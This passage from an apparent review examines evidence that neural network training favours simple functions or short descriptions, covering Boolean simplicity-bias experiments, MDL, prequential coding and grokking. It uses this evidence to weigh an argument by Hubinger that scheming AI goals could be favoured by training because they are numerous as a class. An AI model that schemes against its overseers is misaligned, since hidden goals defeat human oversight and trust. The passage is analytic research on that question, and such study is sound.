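A downward slope in random networks does not prove that simplicity bias makes trained networks generalize, because some other property of the networks could be responsible. One way to test this is to change the bias while keeping the rest of the network the same. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using ten-layer networks whose neurons use tanh, a smooth function that maps its input to a value between −1 and 1.

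They drew the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_w and varied σ_w from 1 to 8. A small σ_w puts the network in an ordered regime, where similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers, while a large σ_w puts it in a chaotic regime, where small differences grow from layer to layer. In samples of 100 million networks, the slope of P(f) against complexity became shallower as σ_w rose. In ReLU networks, the slope hardly changed.

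The team then chose target functions of different complexity. For each target, they used a variant of SGD to train networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until the networks got all 64 right. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit those 64 answers, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. Over 1,000 random starts per target, the ordered networks (σ_w = 1) did much better on simple targets than the chaotic ones (σ_w = 8). The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both did badly on very complex targets.

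The ordered networks most often learned a function simpler than the target, while the chaotic ones typically learned a more complex one. A strong simplicity bias therefore causes errors when the target is complex. In discussing this study, Sterkenburg writes more generally that the biases of deep networks are restrictive assumptions, like those of any other learning method.

The chaotic networks were still strongly biased towards simplicity. Mingard and colleagues estimate that their simplest functions were about 10^25 times more probable than the average function. This was not enough, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has probability proportional to 2^−αK, the probability of getting some function of complexity K is proportional to

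2^K × 2^−αK = 2^((1 − α)K).

When α is 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely, which is close to what the team found in the ordered networks. If α were instead 0.8 (an invented value), a particular function of complexity 20 would be 2^80 times more probable than a particular function of complexity 120, but there would be 2^100 times as many functions of complexity 120. A random network would then be about a million times more likely to compute some function of complexity 120 than one of complexity 20. Hubinger makes the same kind of argument in reply to Belrose and Pope, that each schemer is improbable but schemers are numerous enough to be the more likely outcome as a class.

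Mingard's thesis puts the exponent at 1 in the ordered regime and below 1 in the chaotic one. This exponent corresponds to β, the strength of the preference for short solutions in the previous section. But its value depends on the units of the complexity score and describes random networks computing Boolean functions, so it can't be applied to the length in bits of a language model's goal.

### From the prior to what SGD finds

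Random sampling involves no training, so the prior is relevant to the first premise only if it predicts what SGD finds. Mingard and colleagues tested this with Bayes' rule. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits a random training set of m examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. For m = 64, this probability is about 61% for a function that is wrong on one input out of 128 and about 0.1% for one that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs.

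The team grouped functions by complexity. For each level, they multiplied its prior probability, measured in random networks, by the chance of fitting the training set, averaged over the five most accurate functions at that level. This average depends only on the target and on m. The products, rescaled to add up to 1, predict how often training should end at each level.

Mingard and colleagues compared these predictions with 1,000 training runs, for three targets, several sizes of training set, and both ordered and chaotic networks. The predictions captured the main trends in every case, and averaging over one or fifty functions instead of five made little difference. This is good evidence for the first premise in this setting, because they fixed the complexity score in advance and used no information about SGD to make the predictions. However, the predictions cover only levels of complexity,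 not which function SGD will find at a given level.

The same pattern appeared in networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and on 5,000 colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Raising σ_w or adding layers made random networks compute more complex functions and made trained networks less accurate on new images. Replacing a quarter or half of the digit labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, reduced the advantage of the ordered networks. The team could not calculate the Bayesian prediction for tasks this large, so the evidence here is only that the results resemble the Boolean ones.

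*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) found a larger difference between training and random sampling in networks where every weight is either +1 or −1. For each level of test accuracy, the paper estimated how many weight settings reach it while also classifying every training image correctly. It used a random walk through the weight settings, with a penalty that makes the walk less likely to enter a combination of training and test accuracy the more often it has been there. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the accumulated penalties show how common each one is. The table compares the most common test accuracy among settings that fit the training set with the average test accuracy that gradient descent reached in the same network.

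| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Random settings do far better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, so the architecture alone accounts for a good deal of generalization. Gradient descent adds 30 percentage points of accuracy on MNIST with 30 images and 13.5 with 600. Pakman and colleagues did not measure the complexity of the functions, so the extra accuracy might come from a stronger preference for simplicity or from something else. Either way, a forecast based only on random networks would have underestimated the accuracy of trained ones.

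### The bias depends on the architecture

The claim that neural networks favour simple functions is too general. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) sampled random networks of many designs and measured the complexity of their functions in three ways: how quickly the output varies across the input space, the order of the polynomials needed to approximate the function, and Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures agreed closely.

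ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight size tested. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, complexity rose sharply as the networks got deeper or the weights got larger. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduced complexity. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying signals together, as the attention layers in language models do, increased complexity. The number of neurons per layer did not affect complexity.

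These preferences carried over to trained networks. On a task based on remainders after division, ReLU networks solved the version whose answer varied most slowly. On the two harder versions, they could reach perfect training accuracy and still fail on new cases. Some networks with other activations solved all three versions after the team tuned the scale of the networks' signals.

In another experiment, the labels followed both the shape of a handwritten digit and the colour of a band beside it, so a network could do well in training by using either. Networks biased towards low complexity relied on the colour, the simpler feature. Reliance on the digit peaked in networks with an intermediate bias. This is a small example of training favouring a simple feature over the intended one, and changing the activation and signal scale was enough to change which feature the networks relied on.

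Teney and colleagues also generated text from untrained copies of the language model GPT-2, using 1,000 sets of random weights for each design. The standard design produced fairly repetitive sequences. Switching the activation function to ReLU made them simpler still, while tanh and sine made them more complex. Language models therefore seem to start with some simplicity bias, but the experiment measured only the strings that random models produce, not goals.

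### Starting from a perfect network

The Boolean experiments start from random weights, whereas Abudy and colleagues started theirs from a perfect network. If training favoured the shortest correct network, it would stay there or move to an even shorter one.

Besides the strings of a's followed by the same number of b's described earlier, the team used five artificial languages. One adds an equal number of c's. Two consist of correctly nested brackets, one with a single kind of bracket and the other with two. The last two are nested sums such as ((1+1)+1) and a small fragment of English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep". A perfect network has to give every possible next symbol its exact probability in the language, which is a stricter test than predicting the most likely symbol.

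Gradient descent needs activation functions with usable slopes, so that part of the experiment covered only three languages. The table shows how many more bits than the theoretical optimum the networks needed to encode the test strings, before and after 1,000 passes through the training data.

| Language | Start | No penalty | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's then b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
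| a's, b's, then c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| one kind of bracket | 0.8% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Without a penalty, predictions got only slightly worse, and the networks fitted the training strings better than the perfect network did, by at most three bits. The L1 penalty made even the training fit worse in all three languages, because it pulled the weights towards zero and away from the values that best fit the data. The listed settings include only one penalty strength and one random seed, so a weaker penalty might have done less harm.

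Gradient descent cannot minimize the MDL objective, because the number of bits needed to encode the model changes in jumps as a weight changes. Abudy and colleagues therefore compared MDL with the other penalties using the genetic algorithm described earlier, which could change the architecture as well as the weights. The last four columns give the excess over the optimum on test strings.

| Language | Bits in perfect network | Bits in MDL network | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
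|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, b's, then c's | 241 | 241 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| one kind of bracket | 113 | 113 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| two kinds of bracket | 579 | 327 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| nested sums | 967 | 431 | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| scrap of English | 870 | 414 | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

(The networks without a penalty had a cap on their size. A score can fall slightly below the optimum because the test set is finite.)

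MDL came closest to the optimum in every language, but it did not always keep the perfect network. For the language with two kinds of bracket, it replaced the perfect network with one that took 252 fewer bits to describe. Encoding the training data then took about nine more bits, so the total description was shorter, but predictions on test strings were 2% worse. MDL selects the shortest total description of a particular sample, so an approximation can beat the exact rule when the network for the exact rule takes many more bits.

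The other objectives did worse partly because the networks were allowed to grow. When only the weights could change, every objective stayed within 0.2% of the optimum on the two languages made of a's, b's and c's. On the small fragment of English, L2 still ended 39.3% above the optimum, compared with 0.8% for MDL. All the MDL results come from the genetic algorithm, so they do not show what gradient descent would do with a smooth version of the same objective.

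### A simple function is not a short network

The two sets of experiments are compatible because they score different things. Mingard and colleagues score only the string of outputs, while Abudy and colleagues score the network itself, including every weight written as a fraction. Many weight settings compute the same function. The sampling experiments measure the share of parameter space that all those settings take up together, and the setting with the shortest code is only one point among them.

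Suppose a neuron gives the right answers with any weight between 0.4 and 0.6. The weight 1/2 has a much shorter code than 0.5173, but both produce the same function. If they also have the same training loss, SGD has no tendency to move towards 1/2, and a random draw will almost never hit it exactly. A wide range of workable weights makes the function easy to find without making the final weights short to write down.

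The experiments also differ in whether the candidate solutions fitted the training data equally well. In the Boolean runs, all the candidate functions fitted the training set perfectly, so a mild bias towards simplicity could decide the outcome. In the language experiments, other weights fitted the training sample slightly better than the perfect networks did, so gradient descent could lower the loss by moving away from the perfect networks. A bias that only selects among equally good fits would not have prevented this.

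The experiments also differed in their tolerance for small errors. A Boolean network's answer is rounded to yes or no, so a slight change in its weights usually leaves the function the same. The language networks had to give exact probabilities, and the test on strings of a's and b's included strings with up to 1,000 more a's than any in training. Even a small change in these networks' weights can therefore count as an error.

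The first premise therefore has good support as a claim about which function a small network of a common design learns, with complexity scored by compression, but not as a claim that SGD favours the weights with the shortest code. Hubinger's argument concerns the length of the algorithm that the weights implement, which neither group measured. Researchers also cannot extend the Boolean method to language models by brute force, because each additional yes/no input doubles the length of the string and squares the number of possible functions. For larger networks, they have to work from the behaviour or weights of trained networks.

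## Measuring description length from learning curves

A learning curve shows how well a network predicts new examples as its training set grows. Prequential coding converts that curve into a description length in bits. It needs only ordinary training runs and doesn't require writing down the weights, so it works even for networks that can represent too many functions to list.

### Encoding the labels block by block

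Suppose a sender and a receiver both have 1,600 images, but only the sender knows their yes/no labels. They agree in advance on a network architecture, a training procedure and a random seed, so they get identical networks whenever they train on the same labels. The sender can then transmit the labels in blocks:

1. Divide the labels into blocks, with each boundary at about twice the previous one.
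2. Send the first block with a uniform code, which takes log₂ K bits per label when there are K classes.
3. Train a new network from scratch on all the labels sent so far. The receiver does the same.
4. Encode the next block with that network's probabilities, at −log₂ p bits per label.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no labels remain, then add up the bits.

The receiver can decode each block because it has the same network as the sender. Researchers compute the description length without transmitting anything, by training a network on each prefix of the data and adding up the losses on the block that follows. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, put the block boundaries at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the dataset and so on, so ten training runs were enough.

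This table works through the 1,600 labels with invented losses.

| Network trained on | Labels encoded | Bits per label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (uniform code) | 1–100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| first 100 | 101–200 | 0.80 | 80 |
| first 200 | 201–400 | 0.60 | 120 |
| first 400 | 401–800 | 0.40 | 160 |
| first 800 | 801–1,600 | 0.30 | 240 |

The total is 700 bits, compared with 1,600 for a plain list.

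### Splitting off the model's share

Suppose a network trained on all 1,600 labels has a loss of 0.25 bits on new examples. Someone who had this network from the start could encode the labels in about 1,600 × 0.25 = 400 bits. The prequential code took 300 bits more, because the earlier networks predicted less well. Those 300 bits are the usual estimate of the model's own description length. On a graph, they are the area between the learning curve and a horizontal line at the final loss:

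L(model) ≈ sum over all examples of (loss when the example arrives − final loss)

The area between the learning curve and its final loss is large when the network keeps improving over many examples. It is zero for random labels, because the loss never falls, and small for a trivial pattern, because the loss falls almost at once.

The final loss should be measured on examples outside the training set. If the last network had memorized its 1,600 labels, its loss on them would be close to zero, and the subtraction would assign nearly all 700 bits to the model.

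The split is a heuristic even when done correctly. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that the total is only an upper bound on the shortest description of the labels and model together, and the data term is also only an upper bound. Subtracting one from the other therefore doesn't give a bound on the model's description length. A receiver couldn't rebuild the network from the 300 bits alone.

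*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a code from which a receiver could rebuild a trained network. A student network generates candidate training examples, and a teacher network picks which ones the student trains on. The receiver can generate the same candidates, so the sender only has to send the picks, which take few bits when teacher and student nearly agree. Finzi and colleagues found that the prequential estimate is typically several times larger than the requential one, though the two usually rank datasets similarly. They recommend the prequential estimate for rough rankings because the requential one takes 2 to 10 times as long to compute.

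The estimate also depends on where the curve stops. If a network is still improving, more data lowers the final loss and enlarges the area. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, avoid this by measuring the area above a loss chosen beforehand. This area measures how hard the task is to learn to that tolerance, which makes it easier to compare two learners fairly.

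### Why the code was shorter than earlier ones

Prequential coding is much older than deep learning, but for a long time researchers mostly used variational codes to measure description length in neural networks. A variational code describes each weight by a range of likely values instead of an exact number. A weight that can vary widely without hurting predictions needs little precision, so it takes few bits to encode. The total description length is the number of bits needed to encode these ranges, relative to a prior over weights, plus the average number needed to encode the labels using weights drawn from the ranges.

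Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared the two codes on the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. They chose the network that gave the shortest code in each case.

| Code | MNIST, kilobits | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10, kilobits | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Variational | 24.1 | 95.5% | 89.0 | 61.6% |
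| Prequential | 4.1 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

Writing out every weight at 32 bits would have taken more than 428,000 kilobits for the CIFAR-10 network. The prequential code doesn't need to send the weights because the receiver obtains them by training.

The variational result was surprising because variational training minimizes that code length. Blier and Ollivier suggest three possible causes and leave the question open. The optimization may not have found the best ranges. The ranges may describe the good weight settings poorly because they treat every weight as independent of the others. Or even an exact Bayesian code might be longer than the prequential one. Blier and Ollivier doubt that the choice of prior was the cause, since several priors gave similar results.

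The prequential code is not always shorter than the variational one. Voita and Titov trained small networks to predict a word's part of speech from the internal representations of ELMo, an early language model. Their variational code, which used a different method from Blier and Ollivier's, took 85 kilobits, while their prequential code took 96. Blier and Ollivier's result therefore shows only that one common variational method worked badly on image networks.

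### What the researcher's choices do to the answer

The measured description length depends heavily on the learner. A big network may predict worse than guessing when it has only a few hundred examples, and the extra bits from that stage remain in the total. In Blier and Ollivier's best CIFAR-10 run, the network predicted better than the uniform code after 1,000 labels, but its running total stayed above the uniform code's until about 5,000. Letting the sender switch between networks as the data grew reduced the total from 45.3 to 34.6 kilobits.

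Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, reduced it to about 31.9 kilobits (they report 22,100 nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits). They kept updating one network and replaying old examples instead of retraining from scratch, and corrected the network's overconfidence as the data came in. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, a plain version of their method gave a code length of about 46.7 kilobits. Rescaling the weights in the convolutional layers reduced this to 38.1, and two further adjustments reduced it to 33.6. The data and the basic architecture were the same throughout, so training technique can change a code length by more than a quarter.

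Larger blocks usually make the code longer, because the sender keeps using an outdated network until the block ends. In the invented example, suppose a network trained on 1,200 labels has a loss of 0.27. Adding a block boundary there would save 400 × 0.03 = 12 bits. The entire saving would come from the model's share, which would fall from 300 to 288 bits. Comparisons between two solutions should therefore use the same block boundaries for both.

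The order of the examples also affects the measured description length, since an unrepresentative first block makes early predictions worse. Researchers can reduce this effect by shuffling the data and averaging over several orders, but this doesn't remove the effect of the direction in which they pose the task. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written in two ways, with the moves before the final board position or after it. Both versions contain the same information, but with enough computing power, the board-first version was harder for the networks to predict, and they also learned more structure from it, as measured by the model's share of the description length.

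This sensitivity also lets the code reveal differences that final accuracy misses. Bornschein and colleagues overlaid three handwritten digits in red, green and blue and used the red digit as the label. After 100,000 examples, a network that received only the red channel did about as well on new images as networks that also received green or blue. But its code was about 430 bits shorter, because the other networks needed about 2,000 examples to learn to ignore the extra digits.

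### Which of two rules a network extends

Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) applied prequential coding to inductive bias in *What They Do When in Doubt*. They gave networks training data that fit several rules equally well, then compared how many bits it would take to encode each rule's answers to new inputs.

In one task, the only training example maps a string of *l* a's to a string of 2*l* b's. Given *m* a's, a network could add *l* and produce *m* + *l* b's, multiply by 2 and produce 2*m*, or repeat the memorized 2*l*. Kharitonov and Chaabouni first trained the network on the real example. They then labeled new inputs according to one rule and sent the labels one at a time, retraining the network from the same initial weights after each label. They repeated this for each rule and averaged the results over 100 random seeds, which also varied the order of the new inputs.

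They separately trained 100 networks on the single example and counted how many followed a rule on every new input. The table gives the results for LSTMs without attention (networks that read a string one symbol at a time), with code lengths converted to bits.

| a's in the training example | Add | Multiply | Repeat | Networks that followed a rule perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.7 | 73.3 | 26.8 | 4% add |
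| 10 | 1.0 | 38.3 | 36.3 | 95% add, 1% multiply |
| 15 | 27.8 | 6.7 | 63.0 | 65% multiply, 7% add |
| 20 | 36.7 | 0.4 | 82.7 | 94% multiply |

Most of the successful networks followed the rule with the shortest code. With five a's, two codes were almost the same length, and hardly any network followed a rule perfectly.

The ranking also changes with the architecture. In another task, each training string has a letter to output between two runs of four copies of another letter, as in aaaabaaaa → b. A network could learn to output the middle letter or the fifth letter, which are the same in training. For Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the middle-letter rule took 7 bits and the fifth-letter rule 51. For convolutional networks, the fifth-letter rule took almost no bits and the middle-letter rule 292. This is the language dependence in the invariance theorem, with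 the learner as the programming language. Preferences were more stable within an architecture, reversing in only three of the 136 settings the pair tried.

These results are weaker evidence for a simplicity bias than they appear. As Kharitonov and Chaabouni explain, if all of a rule's answers went in a single block after training, the code length would be the trained network's loss on those answers. A rule would then get a short code because the network already predicted it. Smaller blocks add information about how quickly the network learns a rule after seeing a few of its answers, but the network's existing preference still accounts for part of the code length. The method measures a bias sensitively, even when no network follows any rule perfectly, but it doesn't explain where the bias comes from.

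### When a network abandons a shortcut

Candidate solutions often differ in how well they fit the training data. Photographs of water birds usually show water, so a classifier can do fairly well using only the background. The background is a shortcut feature, one that is easy to use and predicts the label in training but may fail elsewhere. The coloured bands that Teney and colleagues placed beside handwritten digits were also shortcut features.

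Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length to predict when a network will switch from one feature to another. They treat training as if it chose the model that minimizes

L(model) + N × excess loss,

where N is the number of training examples. The excess loss is the number of bits per example that the model needs beyond the best possible predictor. The formula is the expected two-part code with the unavoidable randomness of the labels removed, since that part is the same for every model.

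Plotted against N, each model's total is a straight line that starts at its model cost and rises at the rate of its excess loss. As an illustration, suppose a shortcut costs 200 bits and has an excess loss of 0.30 bits per example, while a more complicated feature costs 2,000 bits and has an excess loss of 0.05. The lines cross where

200 + 0.30N = 2,000 + 0.05N, so N = 1,800 / 0.25 = 7,200.

At 1,000 examples, the shortcut has the shorter description length, 500 bits compared with 2,050 for the complicated feature. At 20,000, the complicated feature has the shorter one, 3,000 bits compared with 6,200. The crossing point is sensitive to the difference in excess loss. If the shortcut's excess loss were 0.10 instead of 0.30, its description length would stay shorter until N = 36,000.

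If both models had the same excess loss, as in Hubinger's argument, the lines would be parallel and the model with the shorter description would be preferred at every N. Marty and colleagues' experiments all concern models with different excess losses, so they do not test this case.

Their benchmark uses 32 × 32 images of handwritten digits. The network has to say whether the digit is at least 5, and each image can offer three clues:

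- The shape of the digit determines the label, except that the researchers can flip a chosen share of the labels at random.
- The colour depends on the label and on which of two environments the image belongs to. In one environment low digits are green and high ones red, and in the other the colours are reversed.
- The watermark is a pattern of 32 black or white pixels along the right edge. Each environment has its own bank of patterns, so a network that memorizes them can tell which environment an image comes from and how to read its colour.

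Scenario A has no watermark and puts a quarter of the images in the second environment. Colour alone predicts the label 75% of the time, which leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label. Shape predicts the label perfectly but is harder to learn. The theory therefore predicts that networks will rely on colour when they have little data and on shape when they have more.

Scenario B splits the images equally between the environments, so colour alone is useless. It also flips 15% of the labels, which limits shape to 85% accuracy. The colour still matches the flipped label, so colour and watermark together predict the label perfectly, but a network has to memorize 100 patterns to use this combination. Networks are predicted to rely on shape at first and abandon it as they get more data. Shape would keep working in a new environment, so more data would make the networks less robust.

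To estimate each model's description length, Marty and colleagues shuffled all but one feature, so that only that feature was useful, then measured the area between the learning curve and the final loss. They also included partly trained models as candidates, since a network might learn only the rough outline of a digit. The predicted switching point is the N at which a different feature starts to give the shortest total description length.

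They then trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on the unshuffled images, using training sets of many sizes. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and recorded how much accuracy fell. The observed switching point is the training set size at which the drop from shuffling one feature overtakes the drop from shuffling the other.

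In both scenarios, the networks changed features at about the predicted size. Marty and colleagues then varied how reliably colour predicted the label in scenario A, and the label noise and number of watermark patterns in scenario B. Networks switched away from colour earlier when it was less reliable. They switched away from shape earlier when the labels were noisier, and later when there were more watermark patterns. Across all the settings, predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the real networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change because each of its candidate models uses a separate set of features.

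### How much of the agreement is built in

Here a "short" solution is one that this learner learns quickly. The claim that training favours short solutions is then almost true by definition, because it means little more than that networks first learn what they learn fastest. A network that needs thousands of examples to learn the watermarks on their own will not rely on them after a few hundred mixed examples. Enlarging the bank of watermarks was therefore bound to delay both the predicted switch and the observed one, which must account for some of the correlation of 0.976.

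Let ℓ(n) be the loss after training on n examples of one isolated feature, and assume the loss is the same on the mixed data. If training stops at n, the code length for the model is the area under the learning curve and above the level ℓ(n), and the code length for the N labels is N × ℓ(n). When further training lowers the loss by a small amount, the model's code length rises by n times that amount and the labels' code length falls by N times it. Further training therefore shortens the total code until n reaches N. The total is then the sum of the losses from the first example to the Nth, which is the ordinary prequential code length. In effect, the theory predicts that a network will rely on the feature whose own learning curve has the smallest accumulated loss over N examples.

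That prediction could have been wrong, because a network might follow a simpler rule and rely on whichever feature currently predicts best. Suppose shape follows the invented learning curve from the start of this section, and colour has a constant loss of 0.5 bits per label. Shape becomes the better predictor after 400 examples, but its accumulated loss stays higher until 1,100, when both totals reach 550 bits. The two rules' predicted switch points from colour to shape therefore differ by a factor of almost three. Changing the noise or complexity would usually move both points in the same direction, however, so a high correlation is only weak evidence for one rule over the other. Comparing the two rules' errors directly would distinguish them, but Marty and colleagues don't report this comparison.

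Several other parts of the result do not follow automatically from how description length is measured. The curves for isolated features do not measure competition between features, and a network that had learned a useful shortcut might have kept it. In scenario B, networks moved away from a feature they had already learned, as predicted. The theory also has no constant that can be adjusted to match the observed sizes, yet the points lie near the line where prediction equals observation, which a high correlation alone would not guarantee.

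This closeness gives a rough estimate of how strongly training responds to length. If each bit used to encode the model counted as only β bits used to encode the data, the crossing in the illustration would move from 7,200 to 7,200β. Predictions made with β = 1 were about right, so these small networks seem to weight the two kinds of bits almost equally. But the estimate of β depends on how length is measured, as does the exponent in the Boolean experiments.

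A stronger test would measure length without using the learner whose behaviour it predicts. The compression score in the Boolean experiments met this condition, because Mingard and colleagues could compute it without training anything. Another option is to measure description lengths with one architecture and use them to predict the choices of another. Kharitonov and Chaabouni's results suggest that this would often fail between convolutional networks and Transformers. Codes that compress the final weights don't use learning speed, but their lengths depend on how the weights are encoded.

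### Pretraining changes the costs

All these model description lengths are for networks that start from random weights. Marty and colleagues argue that pretraining reduces the model description length of some solutions, because a pretrained network has already learned much of the structure those solutions need and can learn a complicated feature from fewer new examples. If pretraining reduced the model description length of the complicated feature in the illustration from 2,000 bits to 500, the crossing would move from 7,200 examples to 300 / 0.25 = 1,200. Reducing both features' model description lengths by 150 bits would not move the crossing, so the effect depends on which one falls more.

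They did not test this, but Voita and Titov had already measured something similar. They encoded several kinds of grammatical label using ELMo's representations, then did so again after replacing the weights above its word-embedding layer with random ones. Pretraining shortened the prequential code by 47% for types of phrase (from 1,081 to 570 kilobits), by 35% for parts of speech, and by only 22% for whether two expressions refer to the same thing. These figures are for the total code length, not the model's share of it, but they show that pretraining helps some tasks much more than others.

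The relevant description length for a goal is therefore its length given the world model, as Carlsmith argued. A goal that takes many examples to learn from random weights might take very few after pretraining, and pretraining might help a rival goal more or less. Tests on language models have to start from the pretrained weights, because a ranking of goals measured in untrained networks could reverse after pretraining.

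## Measuring description length by compressing weights, with grokking as the test case

A trained network is stored as a file of numbers, so the most direct way to measure its description length is to compress the file. Unlike the length of a prequential code, the compressed size doesn't depend on how fast the network learns, and researchers can measure it at every stage of training.

That makes the method well suited to grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has memorized its training data. Alethea Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in small transformers learning arithmetic. Training accuracy reached 100% early, but test accuracy stayed low for thousands more steps before it also rose to 100%. The network fits the training data about equally well before and after this rise. A preference for short descriptions could explain the rise if the generalizing network has a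 shorter description than the memorizing one.

### Why zipping the raw weights fails

The size of a zipped weight file plus the size of the program that unpacks it is an upper bound on the weights' Kolmogorov complexity, but the bound is very loose when most of the file is noise. Training starts from random weights and SGD adds more randomness, which a compressor can't shorten.

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, trained transformers on arithmetic modulo 113, where results wrap around after 112 as hours do on a clock. One matrix in these networks has 128 × 512 = 65,536 weights, or about 2.1 million bits at 32 bits per weight. For addition, the network has to memorize the 2,554 answers in the training set, which take only about 17,400 bits to list, at log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits each. That is less than 1% of the size of the matrix, so a change in what the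 network has learned hardly affects the size of the zipped weights file.

When the team compressed the raw weights with bzip2, a standard compression program, the file size barely changed during training. It dipped slightly when the networks generalized, but too little to interpret without a better measurement. The team could not remove the noise first, because no general procedure can decide whether a string is random.

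### Compressing up to a loss tolerance

JPEG compression makes photographs smaller by dropping detail that the eye doesn't notice. DeMoss and colleagues drop the detail in the weights that the training loss doesn't need. The theory of this kind of trade-off between file size and damage is called rate-distortion theory. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Set a tolerance ε. A simplified network is acceptable if its training loss is within ε of the original network's loss.
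2. Truncate each weight matrix to low rank. Any matrix is a sum of simple matrices, each made by multiplying one column by one row, and a number called a singular value gives the size of each term. The procedure keeps the largest terms until their singular values make up a share τ of the total.
3. Round every remaining number to the nearest multiple of a step size Δ.
4. Compress the result with bzip2.
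5. Try other values of τ and Δ, using earlier results to choose the next ones, and keep the smallest file that meets the tolerance.

Keeping k terms of an m × n matrix takes about k(m + n) numbers instead of mn. For the 128 × 512 matrix, this saves space up to rank 102. Suppose the loss stays within the tolerance at rank 10 with 16 possible rounded values. The matrix then takes 6,400 numbers at 4 bits each, or 25,600 bits, which is about 1/80 of the original size even before bzip2. For whole networks, DeMoss and colleagues report compression 30 to 40 times better than naive methods.

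The main results use ε = 1. If the loss is the usual average in natural-log units, this tolerance allows the simplified network up to 1.44 extra bits per training answer, on average, compared with 6.8 bits for pure guessing. Under MDL, a less arbitrary choice would be the tolerance that gives the shortest two-part code, with the file as the model. The main pattern in the results was the same at every tolerance the team tried.

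### Complexity rises, then falls

There are 113² = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, subtract, multiply or divide. DeMoss and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 20% of the pairs for addition and multiplication, and two-layer transformers on 30% for subtraction and division. They tested on the remaining pairs and used six random seeds.

They compared three kinds of training. The first had no regularization (no penalty or other pressure against complexity), the second used weight decay, and the third combined weight decay with random noise on the weights and a penalty on spectral entropy. Spectral entropy is low when a few singular values dominate a matrix.

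All the regularized networks grokked, and none of the unregularized ones did. In the networks that grokked, the compressed size rose during memorization and fell as test accuracy improved. In the unregularized networks, it rose and generally stayed high. The networks trained with added weight noise and an entropy penalty compressed to the smallest size, but the comparison favours them because the noise prepares a network for rounding and the penalty prepares it for truncation, the two operations the compressor uses.

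The pattern also depends on the compressor. With rounding and bzip2 but no truncation, the files were about twice as large. On addition and subtraction, which were half of the tasks, the rise and fall also disappeared for networks trained with weight decay alone. Compressed size is only an upper bound on description length, so a flat curve can mean that the compressor missed the structure, not that weight decay failed to simplify the network.

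Weight decay can also leave a network complicated while making its weights small. A weight between 0 and λ, stored to a precision of δ, takes log₂(λ/δ) bits. Halving the range saves one bit per weight, but the network can still keep information in the finer digits. (How coarsely the weights can be rounded is closely related to the local learning coefficient, which describes how quickly the volume of nearby low-loss settings shrinks as the tolerance tightens.)

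### Other complexity measures that fall

In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop using a very different code on a 48-layer transformer learning arithmetic modulo 97. They sorted each layer's weights into four bins with equal numbers of weights, cut the resulting grid into 4 × 4 blocks, and looked up each block's complexity. A block counts as simple if small, randomly chosen programs often produce it. Repeating a block adds only the logarithm of the number of copies to the total complexity.

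The total stayed high while the network memorized, then dropped sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 as the network began to generalize. Shrinking all the weights in a layer by the same factor leaves each weight in the same bin, so smaller weights alone can't explain the drop. But the code describes a four-level version of the weights without limiting how much the loss can rise, so that version may not work as a network. Zhang and colleagues argue that simplification drives grokking, but they didn't manipulate this complexity during training to see whether generalization would follow.

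An older measure is based on the network's function rather than its weights. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) defined the linear mapping number in *Grokking as Compression*. It is roughly the number of different linear functions a network switches between. To compute it, they move in a straight line from one input to another and measure how straight the path of the outputs is. If the inputs fall into c equal-sized groups, and the output paths are perfectly straight within groups and not at all straight between them, the number is c.

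In small networks learning addition modulo 31, permutations of four objects and bitwise XOR, the linear mapping number fell steadily between memorization and generalization. It had a simpler relationship to the test loss than the size of the weights did. The result depended on the layer, though, since for addition only the first hidden layer showed the gradual fall. On XOR the number rose again after generalization before falling further, so a network can become more complicated for a while after it generalizes.

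### What the compressed size measures

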